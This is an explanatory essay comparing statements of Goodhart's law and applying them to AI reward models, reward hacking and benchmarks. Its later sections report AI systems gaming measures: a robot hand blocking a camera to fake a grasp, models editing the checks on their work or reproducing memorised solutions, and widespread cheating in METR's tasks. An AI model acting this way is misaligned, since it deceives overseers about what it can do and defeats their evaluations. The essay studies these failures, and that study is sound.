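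It is hard to dispute that there is always some discrepancy, but its existence does not show that selection will stop helping. In the exam with luck, the discrepancy was as large as the goal, and selection never stopped helping. Maier and colleagues also write that avoiding strong Goodhart requires the discrepancy to have a thinner tail than the goal, but the theorems do not establish this. If luck is normal with three times the standard deviation of ability, its tail is far thicker than ability's, yet mean ability still rises from 0.55 in the top 10% of scores to 1.06 in the top 0.1%.

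Maier and colleagues expect a thick tail mainly because human preferences are complex, so the discrepancy can grow in many directions that the proxy does not constrain. Many directions alone are not enough, since a sum of many small independent errors tends towards a normal distribution, which has thin tails. The argument works only if errors can become enormous in a few directions, or if they are largest where the outcome is worst. Both are possible for AI systems, but Maier and colleagues do not show that either is typical, and they acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions. If the tails are unknown, the outcome is unknown too, which may be reason enough for caution.

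Developers would have less need to know the breaking point in advance if they could notice it in time, using the small steps and outside checks that guard against extremal failure. Maier and colleagues think this approach would fail with sufficiently capable systems, which would have an incentive to resist correction and could cause irreversible harm. That argument may be right, but it depends on claims about how such systems behave, and theorems about tails do not support it.

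A separate theoretical result supports moderate optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) measures how much information a proxy contains about the true goal. It concludes that a sufficiently capable system that maximises the proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of this information. But even with a modest amount, some proxy exists for which a sufficiently constrained system improves on the present state. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' law".

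Neither paper gives developers a way to work out where to set the limit. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity. But the size of a safe margin depends on the breaking point, which they say nobody can locate in advance.

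## What the statements share and where they differ

People use the name "Goodhart's law" both for Strathern's remark about degree classes and for the theorems on selection, which involve no bonuses, cheating or changes of policy. The differences are easier to see in the call centre example, where each claim leads to a different prediction.

### Five predictions for one call centre

Suppose the company has 1,000 agents, who on average close six calls and solve five problems an hour. Past data on individual agents fit the line

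solved = 0.5 + 0.75 × closed.

Goodhart's sentence applies once the managers use this line for control. They want eight solved problems an hour, so they push for ten closed calls. Goodhart would expect the line to stop fitting. Closed calls might explain 60% of the variation in solved problems between agents at first, but only 10% a year later. The average number of solved problems could rise or fall, because his sentence is only about the relation between closed calls and solved problems.

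Lucas's argument applies even if nobody is trying to change either number. Say the company starts putting repeat callers at the front of the queue. Callers can now ring back without a long wait, so they hang up sooner. Agents close eight calls an hour but still solve only five problems, while the old line predicts 6.5. Lucas would add that an analyst who knew how much callers dislike waiting could have forecast the change.

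Campbell's laws concern the difference between light and heavy use of a figure. For example, agents might falsely log one call in 50 and solve 4.9 problems an hour when the bonus is £20 a month, but falsely log one in ten and solve four an hour when it is £200.

Strathern's example of the 2.1 corresponds to an office where everyone meets the target honestly. Agents used to average between four and eight closed calls. Now 950 of them average between 10 and 10.5. Callers may be getting more help than ever, but the averages are so close together that a manager who wants to promote the best agent learns almost nothing from them.

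In the formal version, the proxy can fail even if the agents don't know that anyone is counting. Suppose that the number of problems agents solve per hour is normally distributed with a mean of five and a standard deviation of one, and that each agent closes exactly one more call than she solves. Ten agents have faulty telephones that add another five calls an hour to their counts. The 100 agents with the highest counts solve 6.6 problems an hour on average, but the top ten solve only 5.3 because nearly all of them have faulty telephones.

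| | Goodhart | Lucas | Campbell | Strathern | Formal version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What exerts the pressure? | An authority using a regularity for control | A new policy | Decisions based on an indicator | A target that people expect each other to meet | Selection by the proxy |
| What breaks? | A relation between two quantities | The estimated parameters of a model | The indicator and the activity it monitors | The measure's power to rank, its link with the goal, or its honesty | The benefit of further selection, or the correlation between proxy and goal |
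| Must anyone respond or cheat? | The wording leaves this open | People respond, but nobody cheats | People respond, often by cheating | People respond, with or without cheating | No |
| Does the goal suffer? | Not necessarily | Only if officials act on a wrong forecast | Yes | Sometimes | It depends on the errors |
| What support did the author offer? | Limited observation of money-supply figures | Theoretical models with worked examples | Anecdotes from several countries | Examples and an interpretation of university audit | Proofs and simulations |
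| What would count against it? | Regularities that usually survive long use for control | A large, well-understood policy change that leaves the parameters alone | Heavier use without more corruption | A target that remains a good measure | Only a flaw in the proof, though real errors may not meet its assumptions |

### Matching the statements to the four types

Manheim and Garrabrant warn that their four types do not match the original statements, because nobody had set those out formally. Lucas's argument comes closest to matching one of the types, causal failure. In both his argument and their windmill example, someone relies on a relation and changes it by acting. But Manheim and Garrabrant describe causal failure as the result of trying to raise a proxy, and a government that announces a tax rebate may not be trying to raise one.

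Campbell's laws mainly concern adversarial failure, and most of his cases are cobra effects, in which a reward or threat prompts the behaviour. But part of his claim falls outside the scheme, which defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the relation between proxy and goal. If a bonus made every agent solve one fewer problem an hour and left the differences between agents unchanged, the correlation between proxy and goal would be as strong as before. Callers would still be worse off, which is the harm to the activity that Campbell had in mind.

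Strathern's example of the home helps is a causal failure, since a council can hire more home helps without feeding elderly people better. Her example of the 2.1 fits none of the types well. It most resembles the fall in correlation among students with similarly high marks, but a college selects those students, whereas nearly everyone has reached the threshold for a 2.1.

The formal results describe regressional failure when the error is independent of the goal, and often extremal failure when the error depends on the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional failure the most fundamental type and say it is unavoidable. How much it matters depends on whether the errors are heavy-tailed.

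Goodhart's own sentence doesn't include a mechanism, so it is consistent with all four types. The events behind it look most like causal failure, because the Bank of England's reform changed the relation the Bank planned to use.

### Are Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique the same?

Steele quotes a passage in which Goodhart makes an argument very similar to Lucas's. Goodhart wrote that past statistical relations "depended on the particular kind of policy aim pursued by the authorities", so they might not continue if the policy changed.

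In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart says that his law contains the core of the Lucas critique but is more general. He describes that core as people changing their behaviour under a new form of control, usually because they now have an incentive to meet the target. This differs somewhat from Lucas's argument, which applies even when people have no target to meet, as when a household saves most of a one-off tax rebate. Goodhart's description better fits a hospital or call centre whose staff are given targets.

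He calls the law more general because the authorities also change their own behavior so that they can claim success. For example, managers who have promised the board ten closed calls an hour might decide to count a transferred call as closed. Lucas's argument does not cover this, because the government in his models follows a policy rule and has no figures that it needs to make look good.

Two other cases fit Goodhart's sentence but not Lucas's argument. In Friedman's thermostat, a correlation disappears although people behave as before. In Steele's example, more babies are born a year or so after shops sell more wedding rings. A government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would probably find that couples married and had children without rings. The relation would fail because rings do not cause births, even if nobody's expectations about policy changed.

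Lucas's argument also covers cases that Goodhart's sentence does not. For example, the new rule for repeat callers changes the relation between closed calls and solved problems even if the managers have never used that relation. So neither claim contains the other, but both apply to the case that interested both men, a central bank that relies on an estimated equation.

Steele thinks Goodhart's law is more pessimistic than Lucas's critique, because Lucas allows that forecasters can build people's likely reactions into the model. Taken literally, Goodhart's sentence implies that such a model would also tend to fail once someone used it for control. Goodhart himself doesn't seem to believe this, since his 2023 paper with Hennessy recommends building people's reactions into machine learning models. He and Lucas may therefore disagree less than their wording suggests.

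### Who was first?

Lucas presented his paper at a conference in April 1973, more than two years before Goodhart spoke in Sydney in 1975. Radix UK's *Big data* dates Lucas's paper by its publication in 1976, and so claims that Goodhart upstaged him.

Jeffery Rodamar argued in *There ought to be a law!* (2018) that Campbell deserves the credit over Goodhart because versions of Campbell's law date back to 1969. Manheim and Garrabrant say that Campbell "arguably" came first. Manheim later wrote without qualification that Campbell noticed the problem first and Goodhart did so independently.

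The famous wording of Campbell's law comes from his 1976 paper, and an earlier version of that paper appeared in a conference volume in 1975, the year of Goodhart's remark, so Rodamar's case depends on older texts. Campbell's *Reforms as Experiments* (1969) discusses a jump in recorded thefts in Chicago after a new police chief took over, which Campbell attributed to changes in record-keeping. He also warned that officials who have staked their careers on a programme cannot risk an honest evaluation of it. Both points are part of Campbell's law, and they are close to, but not the same as, the claim that corruption grows as people use an indicator more.

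Neither Goodhart nor Campbell was the first to observe that people distort a number when others judge them by it. Campbell cited Ridgway's 1956 essay and Blau's research on employment offices. In 1940, the sociologist Robert Merton had described how bureaucrats come to treat a means as an end, which he called the displacement of goals. Steven Kerr's *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, another well-known essay on the subject, came out in 1975.

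Haavelmo explained in 1944 that a relation in past data may not survive a change of policy, and Lucas developed the idea in 1973. Campbell has no claim to it. Goodhart has a good claim to the short sentence about control, but perhaps to little else. Rodamar's dates support Campbell's priority over Goodhart on indicators, but they are irrelevant to the econometric idea.

### Are they laws?

Goodhart's "will tend to" can mean either that pressure makes a regularity more likely to collapse or that most regularities collapse under pressure. Suppose researchers list 100 regularities and persuade officials to use 50 of them, chosen at random, for control. After five years, 20 of those 50 have broken down. So have ten of the other 50, since social and economic relations often break down anyway. Pressure has doubled the failure rate, so the first reading holds, but the second does not, because 30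 of the 50 regularities used for control have survived.

Nobody seems to have made a comparison like this. Writers on the subject collect failures, which make better stories than successes, but failures alone can't show how often proxies fail. The studies of schools in Chicago and hospitals in England compare more pressure with less, but each covers only a few indicators.

Many measures have remained reliable in use, but not all of them are exceptions to Goodhart's law. The Bank of England's M1 equation stayed fairly accurate after 1971, but nobody was then trying hard to control M1. The count of smallpox cases remained a good measure under heavy pressure, but it measured the goal almost directly. A clear exception would need two different quantities whose relation had been estimated beforehand. Officials would have to work hard to change one of them for years, and independent measurements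 would have to show that the other still responded as before. The relation between hand-washing and infectious disease comes close to meeting these conditions.

Friedman's thermostat makes such tests harder, because successful control can hide a relation that still holds. Varying policy at random could show whether the relation has collapsed or is only hidden, but few officials would agree to do that.

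Strathern's sentence has no "tend to", so a single target that remains a good measure refutes it as worded, and the smallpox count is one. The economist Jon Danielsson's version, "Any statistical relationship will break down when used for policy purposes", is open to the same objection. Lucas's claim about "any change in policy" may be true of very small changes, but their effects are too small to matter. The formal results are theorems, so they hold whenever their assumptions are met.

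Campbell's claim is perhaps the most like a scientific law, because researchers can check whether an indicator's corruption rises with its use by comparing places or periods. His own example of the cost-of-living index suggests that the relation is not universal. In practice, "Goodhart's law" works better as a warning to look for a particular kind of failure than as a prediction that it will happen.

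### Proxy failure as a common mechanism

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*) proposes a single mechanism behind all these statements and calls it "proxy failure". It opens with an example from Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid for dead rats because they feared plague. When the bodies became a nuisance, the officials paid one cent for each tail instead. Soon people saw live rats without tails, perhaps spared to breed, and some residents farmed rats. When the programme ended, the farmers released their rats, which were now worthless.

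In their terms, a "regulator" pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting "agents" according to a proxy. The agents need not be people. A biologist once saw 18 newborn opossums race for 13 teats. The race favours quick infants, so speed serves as a proxy for health. But an infant that puts its growth into strong forearms can beat a healthier one that has developed evenly.

John and colleagues give three reasons why regulators can rarely do without proxies. Regulators cannot observe many goals directly, they cannot foresee every consequence of an action, and they need to rank all the options in a single order to choose consistently.

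Two conditions create a pressure that pushes the proxy away from the goal:

- The regulator's feedback has consequences for the agents, so that high values of the proxy bring rewards or survival.
- The system is complex enough to contain ways of raising the proxy that are partly independent of the goal.

In the call centre, solving a problem quickly serves the goal and raises the number of closed calls. Hanging up raises only that number, while taking time to check that a repair has worked serves only the goal. A bonus for closed calls therefore leads staff to check less and hang up more. John and colleagues expect the pressure to cause more trouble in more complex systems, but acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested this.

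In a University of Bonn (2023) piece about the article, the researchers say that the pressure need not make a measure useless, and that much of their work is about what limits it. One limit is pressure on the regulator itself. If a sales department rewards staff for the number of calls they make, staff may cut calls short and sell less. In a competitive market, the company then has to fix the measure or risk bankruptcy, whereas a government office may keep a bad measure for decades.

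Regulators can also respond by demanding more. When teachers give higher grades, employers ask for higher grades, and then for something besides grades. John and colleagues call this a "proxy treadmill". It is hard for one institution to opt out. When Princeton University limited high grades, no other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually dropped the policy.

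On this account, "will tend to" describes a pressure that other forces may outweigh, which is a sensible reading. The account fits Campbell's cases best and Lucas's worst. John and colleagues list the Lucas critique as an example, with market participants as the agents and interest and inflation rates as the proxy. But they define a proxy as an output or property of each agent that the regulator uses in its feedback. The national inflation rate doesn't fit that definition, because it isn't a property of any one household and the government doesn't reward households for it.

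The formal results fit only with some adjustment. John and colleagues treat regressional and extremal failure as problems of inference, in which nothing in the world has to change until someone acts on the mistaken conclusion. They also consider adversarial failure a special case of causal failure. They have no formal model of their own and say it is unclear what one would look like. *Against proxy*, a philosophy paper that adopts their term, still treats when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes as an open question. It also points out that proxies let people make decisions when their real values are too complicated to measure.

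In one of the replies published with the article, Jonathan Bartlett objects that John and colleagues have no objective way to identify the goal of a system that nobody designed. An artificial sweetener, for example, triggers the taste receptors that normally detect sugar, which is a failure if the goal is to find energy and a success if the goal is to lose weight. John and colleagues accept that every claim of failure assumes a particular goal. Bartlett suggests counting a process as goal-directed only if the system spends energy on it and the process helps keep the system going. His objection is serious for animals and markets, but it matters less in a call centre, where the managers can state their goal.

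Bartlett also argues that natural selection can only remove or favour what already exists. A person can act for the sake of a future result, but selection does not favour a mutation that only might help later. This weakens the analogy between a cheating employee and an opossum with strong forearms, but it does not refute the idea of a common pressure, since chance variation can still supply new ways of raising a proxy. People will probably find such ways much faster because they can plan several steps ahead.

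In their account of addiction, John and colleagues treat the brain's dopamine signal as a proxy for what is good for a person, and say that drugs raise the signal without the benefit. George Ainslie, a psychiatrist who studies self-control, replies that drugs reward people through the same process as any other choice, so something else has to separate a failed proxy from an ordinary goal. He proposes using time to tell them apart. Someone with an addiction may want the drug when it is close at hand but reject it when thinking about next month, and for Ainslie a real goal is one that survives such temporary preferences. He adds that a proxy can become a goal in its own right if it makes a good enough story, and then it is no longer obvious which goal the proxy is failing to serve.

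## Proxy rewards and benchmarks in AI

Developers training a chatbot might want it to give answers that people would find helpful if they had time to check them. Nobody can measure this for the huge number of answers a model writes during training, so developers use a proxy that a computer can calculate.

### How a reward model becomes the target

People first compare pairs of answers to the same question and say which they prefer. The developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, so that the scores predict these choices:

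chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%.

The score, so far only a prediction, becomes a target once the developers use it to decide what the language model writes. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. In *reinforcement learning*, the developers adjust the language model itself to make high-scoring answers more likely.

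The score can differ from the goal because the reward model predicts people's choices wrongly, or because people choose something they do not really want. In a 2017 experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues, people judged from a camera image whether a robot hand had grasped a ball. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp. A reward model that predicted those judgements perfectly would still have given this trick a high score.

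### A model in place of people

Measuring how performance on the real goal changes as the proxy score rises would require people to judge a vast number of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this expense by replacing people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

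The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised language model and the one they started with. The gold scores fitted

gold score = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

gold score = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where the starting model scores zero, and α and β depend on the reward model. The second curve is probably wrong very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

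For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The table shows the first curve for α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen only for illustration.

| Answers to choose from (rounded) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 2 | 1 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

In this example, choosing from 22,000 answers is no better than choosing from six. Choosing from more than 150 is *over-optimisation*, which means optimising a proxy past the point where the goal stops improving. In general, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance.

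Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. This makes the formula more convincing than a curve fitted to all the results afterward.

Larger reward models performed better, because β fell smoothly as they grew. In the example above, halving β would double the height of the peak and move it from 150 answers to 24 million. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model.

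The reward model may extend a pattern too far. If longer answers are usually better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length where extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues saw this in other experiments, where optimised models wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones. They attributed β mainly to such extremal failures and α to regressional failure, but in a forum discussion of the paper, a commenter who was apparently one of them conceded that the division is partly blurry.

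One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, a small proxy model scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, its top answer was a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score than the sponge but a much lower gold score. Among 30,000, its top answer was about a pothole, and the gold model also rated that answer above the sponge, so the gold model was an imperfect judge too. The experiment measures only the gap between the two models, not the gap between the gold model and people.

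The rise and fall also occurs in some newer methods that train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues studied these methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), using GPT-4 to judge which answers were better. The reinforcement learning curve fitted these results too, with half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Penalising long answers during training did not prevent the decline. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, from a course on training with human feedback, describes the same pattern recurring in practice, with the training reward still rising after scores on other evaluations have started to fall.

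### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with newer models to find out how the best achievable gold score depends on the number of comparisons. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 questions users had asked chatbots, had a language model write 600 answers to each, and trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then tested each proxy on 128 new questions, using it to choose from up to 8,192 answers to each.

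Their prediction comes from a simple model in which the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The best of N such answers is about σ√(2 ln N) above average when N is large. A set of C comparisons covers at most 2C answers, so it cannot help anyone do better than pick the best of those. If a share p of the answers is relevant to a given question, and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow, then

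gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pC)}).

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Developers who allow too little divergence waste data, and those who allow too much optimise beyond what the data can support. In best-of-n sampling, doubling the number of comparisons therefore justifies choosing from at most about twice as many answers.

For the smallest proxy, the peak gold score rose almost linearly with √(ln C), where C is the number of comparisons. The fit had an R² of 0.992 (1 would be perfect), compared with only 0.571 for a straight line in C itself. Returns to data therefore diminish quickly. According to the fitted line, doubling the comparisons from 300,000 to 600,000 would add only about a tenth as much to the score as going from 600 to 300,000 did. The pattern held when Aouad and colleagues made the labels so noisy that a third of them changed.

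The evidence for the square root is weaker. A straight line in ln C fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, at 0.990, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The square root fitted the larger proxies better. Aouad and colleagues also prove that, with enough well-chosen comparisons and a suitable proxy, the gain can come within a constant factor of the upper limit. These results concern the best achievable score, so they explain why that score is limited but not why the gold score falls after its peak. The judge was a model, as in the earlier experiment.

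### Rewards that leave something out

One reason the goal can fall is that the reward omits something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The goal is the sum of all four, but the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Users' attention and the space on the page are limited, so the sum of the squares of the four quantities cannot exceed 100.

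Suppose the site starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The goal is then 16 and the proxy is 2. As the system moves attention towards revenue and engagement, all four quantities reach 5, and the goal reaches its highest possible value, 20. The system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero. The proxy and the goal are then both about 14.1, which is lower than the goal was at the start.

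The loss in this example is limited because no quantity falls below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when the loss has no limit. Suppose the only quantities are watch time w and well-being z, where w + z cannot exceed 10 and negative well-being means harm. If each quantity x contributes 1 − 2^(−x) to the goal, then w = z = 5 gives about 1.9. Raising watch time to 15 lowers well-being to −5 and the goal to about −30, and raising it to 20 lowers the goal to about −1,000. If the goal were w + z instead, it would stay at 10, because each extra hour of watching would make up for the lost well-being.

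Their theorem covers any proxy that leaves out at least one quantity. They prove that fully optimising such a proxy will push the goal below any level u, provided that the omitted quantity can fall far enough and the possible states worth at least u form a bounded set. One of those states has the highest proxy value in the set, but the system can always exceed that value by taking a little more from the omitted quantity and adding to one that the proxy covers. The new state has a higher proxy value than any state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u.

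Whether this matters in practice depends on whether people can offset the loss of one thing with more of another, and on whether the system can push things that far. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that designers could reward the system for leaving alone whatever the proxy omits, or could revise the proxy at regular intervals. The website's designers, for example, might notice that diversity was falling and add it to the next version of the proxy.

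### When a proxy cannot be hacked

*Reward hacking* means that an AI system obtains a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask what properties a proxy must have to rule it out. They call a proxy hackable if switching from one policy (a rule for choosing actions) to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

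Their example is a robot that can clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic and bedroom, it is unhackable, because raising it requires cleaning at least one more of those rooms, which makes up for any neglect of the kitchen. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because the robot scores more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner values the two rooms more.

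The safe proxy stops being safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the kitchen, while another cleans the attic one day in ten and otherwise does nothing. The attic policy scores 0.1 on the proxy and the kitchen policy scores zero, but the kitchen policy is worth ten times as much to the owner. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all random policies are available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant.

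A safe and useful proxy can exist if the robot has only a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding the condition that the policies must differ in more than one respect. If they differ only in how often the robot cleans the attic, for example, every reward ranks them in the same order, in reverse order or all equal, so no proxy can differ from the true reward and still be safe.

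The definition is very strict, because a proxy counts as hackable if any possible change could raise it and lower the true reward, even if training is unlikely to make that change. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite a study by Alexander Pan and colleagues that tried flawed rewards in nine settings and found reward hacking in five. A hackable proxy can therefore still be useful, depending on how far developers optimise it.

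### Stopping in time

Jacek Karwowski and colleagues explained the rise and fall geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Suppose the robot has an hour and spends x minutes on the kitchen, y minutes on the attic and the rest idle. The owner's true reward and the proxy are

G = 3x + y and M = x + 2y.

If the robot starts idle and training follows the steepest increase in the proxy, the robot adds two minutes in the attic for each minute in the kitchen. Both rewards rise until the hour is full, at 20 minutes in the kitchen and 40 in the attic, when both equal 100. From then on, the robot can raise the proxy only by moving time from the kitchen to the attic. Each minute it moves adds 1 to the proxy and subtracts 2 from the true reward. When the robot spends the whole hour in the attic, the proxy is 120 and the true reward is 60.

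The two rewards, drawn as arrows on a graph of x and y, point 45 degrees apart, which is close enough for both to rise while the robot can move freely. The problem begins when the robot reaches the boundary and has to slide along an edge instead of following the proxy's arrow.

Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a rule for early stopping. If developers know that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, they should stop training once its direction is more than 90° − θ from the proxy. If θ is 45°, the limit is also 45°. The edge lies about 72° from the proxy's arrow, which is over this limit, so training would stop when the hour was full, with the true reward at 100.

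Up to that point, no true reward within the stated angle can have fallen. But the rule can stop too soon. If the owner cared even more about the attic than its weight in the proxy reflected, moving time out of the kitchen would have helped her. The developers also need a reliable value for θ, which requires some knowledge of the true reward.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping. The penalty kept the trained model closer to the starting model, but did not improve the gold score at a given distance from it. They cautioned that this result might depend on the details of their set-up.

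Developers can also go further by using fresh data. If they split a distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model before each, the reinforcement learning formula predicts that the gold score will be βd ln k higher. This prediction assumes that each new reward model is as accurate as the last and that the distances simply add up, and it cannot hold for unlimited k.

Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy address much more capable systems in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. The designer has to specify the proxy before the system learns which outcomes it can bring about. If each outcome has only a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, a proxy that identifies a single safe outcome is almost useless. It needs about a million such outcomes so that one is likely to be available. The amount of information the proxy needs is therefore at least

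(1 / chance that the most attainable outcome is attainable) × information needed to pick out a safe outcome.

The second factor is itself a KL divergence, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

The result depends heavily on the numbers assumed. Suppose rewards run up to 1, an average of 0.5 counts as safe, and a capable system pursuing an arbitrary reward would average about one millionth. The second factor is then about nine bits, and the total is nine million bits. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least nine million comparisons. That is 30 times the largest dataset that Aouad and colleagues used, but it is not astronomical. Marklund and colleagues get a far larger total because they assume that describing one safe outcome takes terabytes.

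Their main theorem also assumes that knowing whether one outcome is good gives no information about any other, but reward models are useful because they generalise. They consider the case where similar outcomes share a reward, and argue that the total would still be prohibitive if similar outcomes also tend to be attainable together. That condition is plausible for some tasks, but they have not measured it for any.

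Under the paper's "Goldilocks' law", a limited system can gain from an imperfect proxy. A short calculation illustrates the idea. The system starts from a mixture of policies that reflect no knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes, and moves towards higher proxy values subject to a KL penalty. When optimisation pressure is very weak, the average goal value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy and goal among the starting policies, so a little optimisation must help if the two are positively correlated. The law requires some starting policies to be better than others. Even then, the gain may be tiny, and the theorem does not show that the proxy a developer already has will improve the outcome.

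### Benchmarks as targets

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Developers publish the scores and use them to compare their models with competitors' and to decide what to release, so benchmarks are targets even when nobody trains directly on the score.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 programming problems. It is *saturated* if every new model solves 98 or more of them. As with Strathern's 2.1, the score no longer separates the candidates, although the models can still solve the problems. The remedy is a harder benchmark. The benchmark is *contaminated* if the solutions were in the models' training data, because a model may then reproduce a solution to a problem it could not have solved. It is *gamed* if, for example, a model edits the program that checks its work. Unlike saturation, contamination and gaming are failures of the proxy, because a high score is no longer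 good evidence that a model can solve the problems.

SWE-bench takes real problems from public software projects and checks each solution with the project's own tests. SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 human-checked problems, became a standard measure of programming ability. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) summarises the audit behind this decision. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models from several developers could reproduce some reference solutions from memory.

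OpenAI picked problems that models tended to fail, where flawed tests are most likely, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It represents about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If no correct solution could pass those 82, a model could not legitimately score above 84%, and the best models were already near 80%.

A test that rejects correct solutions makes a model look worse than it is, and a memorised solution makes it look better. The two faults may also interact. For example, a test might require a function name that the problem never mentions. A model that remembers the reference solution would pass, while one that writes its own correct solution would fail. Above a certain score, further gains would then reflect memory more than skill.

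Landgrebe and Smith argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, and cite the audit to reject benchmark scores as evidence against this claim. They note that leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark designed to limit contamination, while comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. They admit that SWE-bench Pro also has longer and harder tasks, so the gap does not measure contamination. Unreliable scores also do not support their broader conclusion, because a model may have an ability that the scores fail to establish.

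Contamination is hard to rule out. Landgrebe and Smith describe a study by Deng and colleagues, who hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and found that some commercial models could fill it in. A model would be unlikely to produce the wording of a wrong answer from knowledge of the subject alone. Landgrebe and Smith also cite a review of 55 studies, which concluded that no detection method is reliable in all cases.

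METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes estimates of a model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is judged by how long skilled people need to do the task. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

The scoring of cheating can greatly change a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take people 16 hours. It solves four honestly, passes four by cheating and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 40% of the time, and its horizon is below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80% and the horizon is well above 16 hours. How far above depends on the results for much longer tasks. If the benchmark has few of those, the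 estimate depends mostly on the shape of the curve that the researchers fit, and a few runs can change the estimate a lot.

Someone who wants the work done would count cheating as failure. But this may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. To find out, METR would have to remove the shortcuts and run the tasks again, because a better scoring rule cannot settle the question.

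### Selection, changed relations and cheating

Best-of-n sampling involves only selection. The language model stays the same and does not respond to the reward model, so the formal version of Goodhart's law fits best. Selection can distort a leaderboard in the same way. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models. A study by Singh and colleagues, cited by Landgrebe and Smith, found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. If a company tests 20 equally good versions and each rating has a random error of about 10 points, the top-rated one will look about 19 points better than it is. This is the optimiser's curse, but a company that knowingly exploits it is also gaming the leaderboard.

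Contamination more closely fits Goodhart's original statement that a regularity collapses. Among models that had never seen the problems, high scores correlated with programming skill. Once the problems and solutions are on the public internet, they enter the training data and change that relation, even if no developer intends it. Lucas's argument fits less well because nobody is revising their expectations about a policy. A developer who deliberately trains on the test problems is more like the contractors in Texarkana who taught children the answers.

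Reinforcement learning against a reward model falls between selection and a changed relation. Training changes what the language model writes until its answers no longer resemble those the reward model learned from. The reward model has not changed, but its scores are less accurate for the new answers. Extremal failure describes this better than any of the four original statements.

Cheating on a test of ability fits both Campbell's first law and the adversarial type in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme. Gao and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their models were not capable enough to actively manipulate the proxy, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that were. The range in METR's estimate shows that cheating is now common enough to dominate a measurement, though cheating on a task differs from deliberately manipulating a reward model during training.

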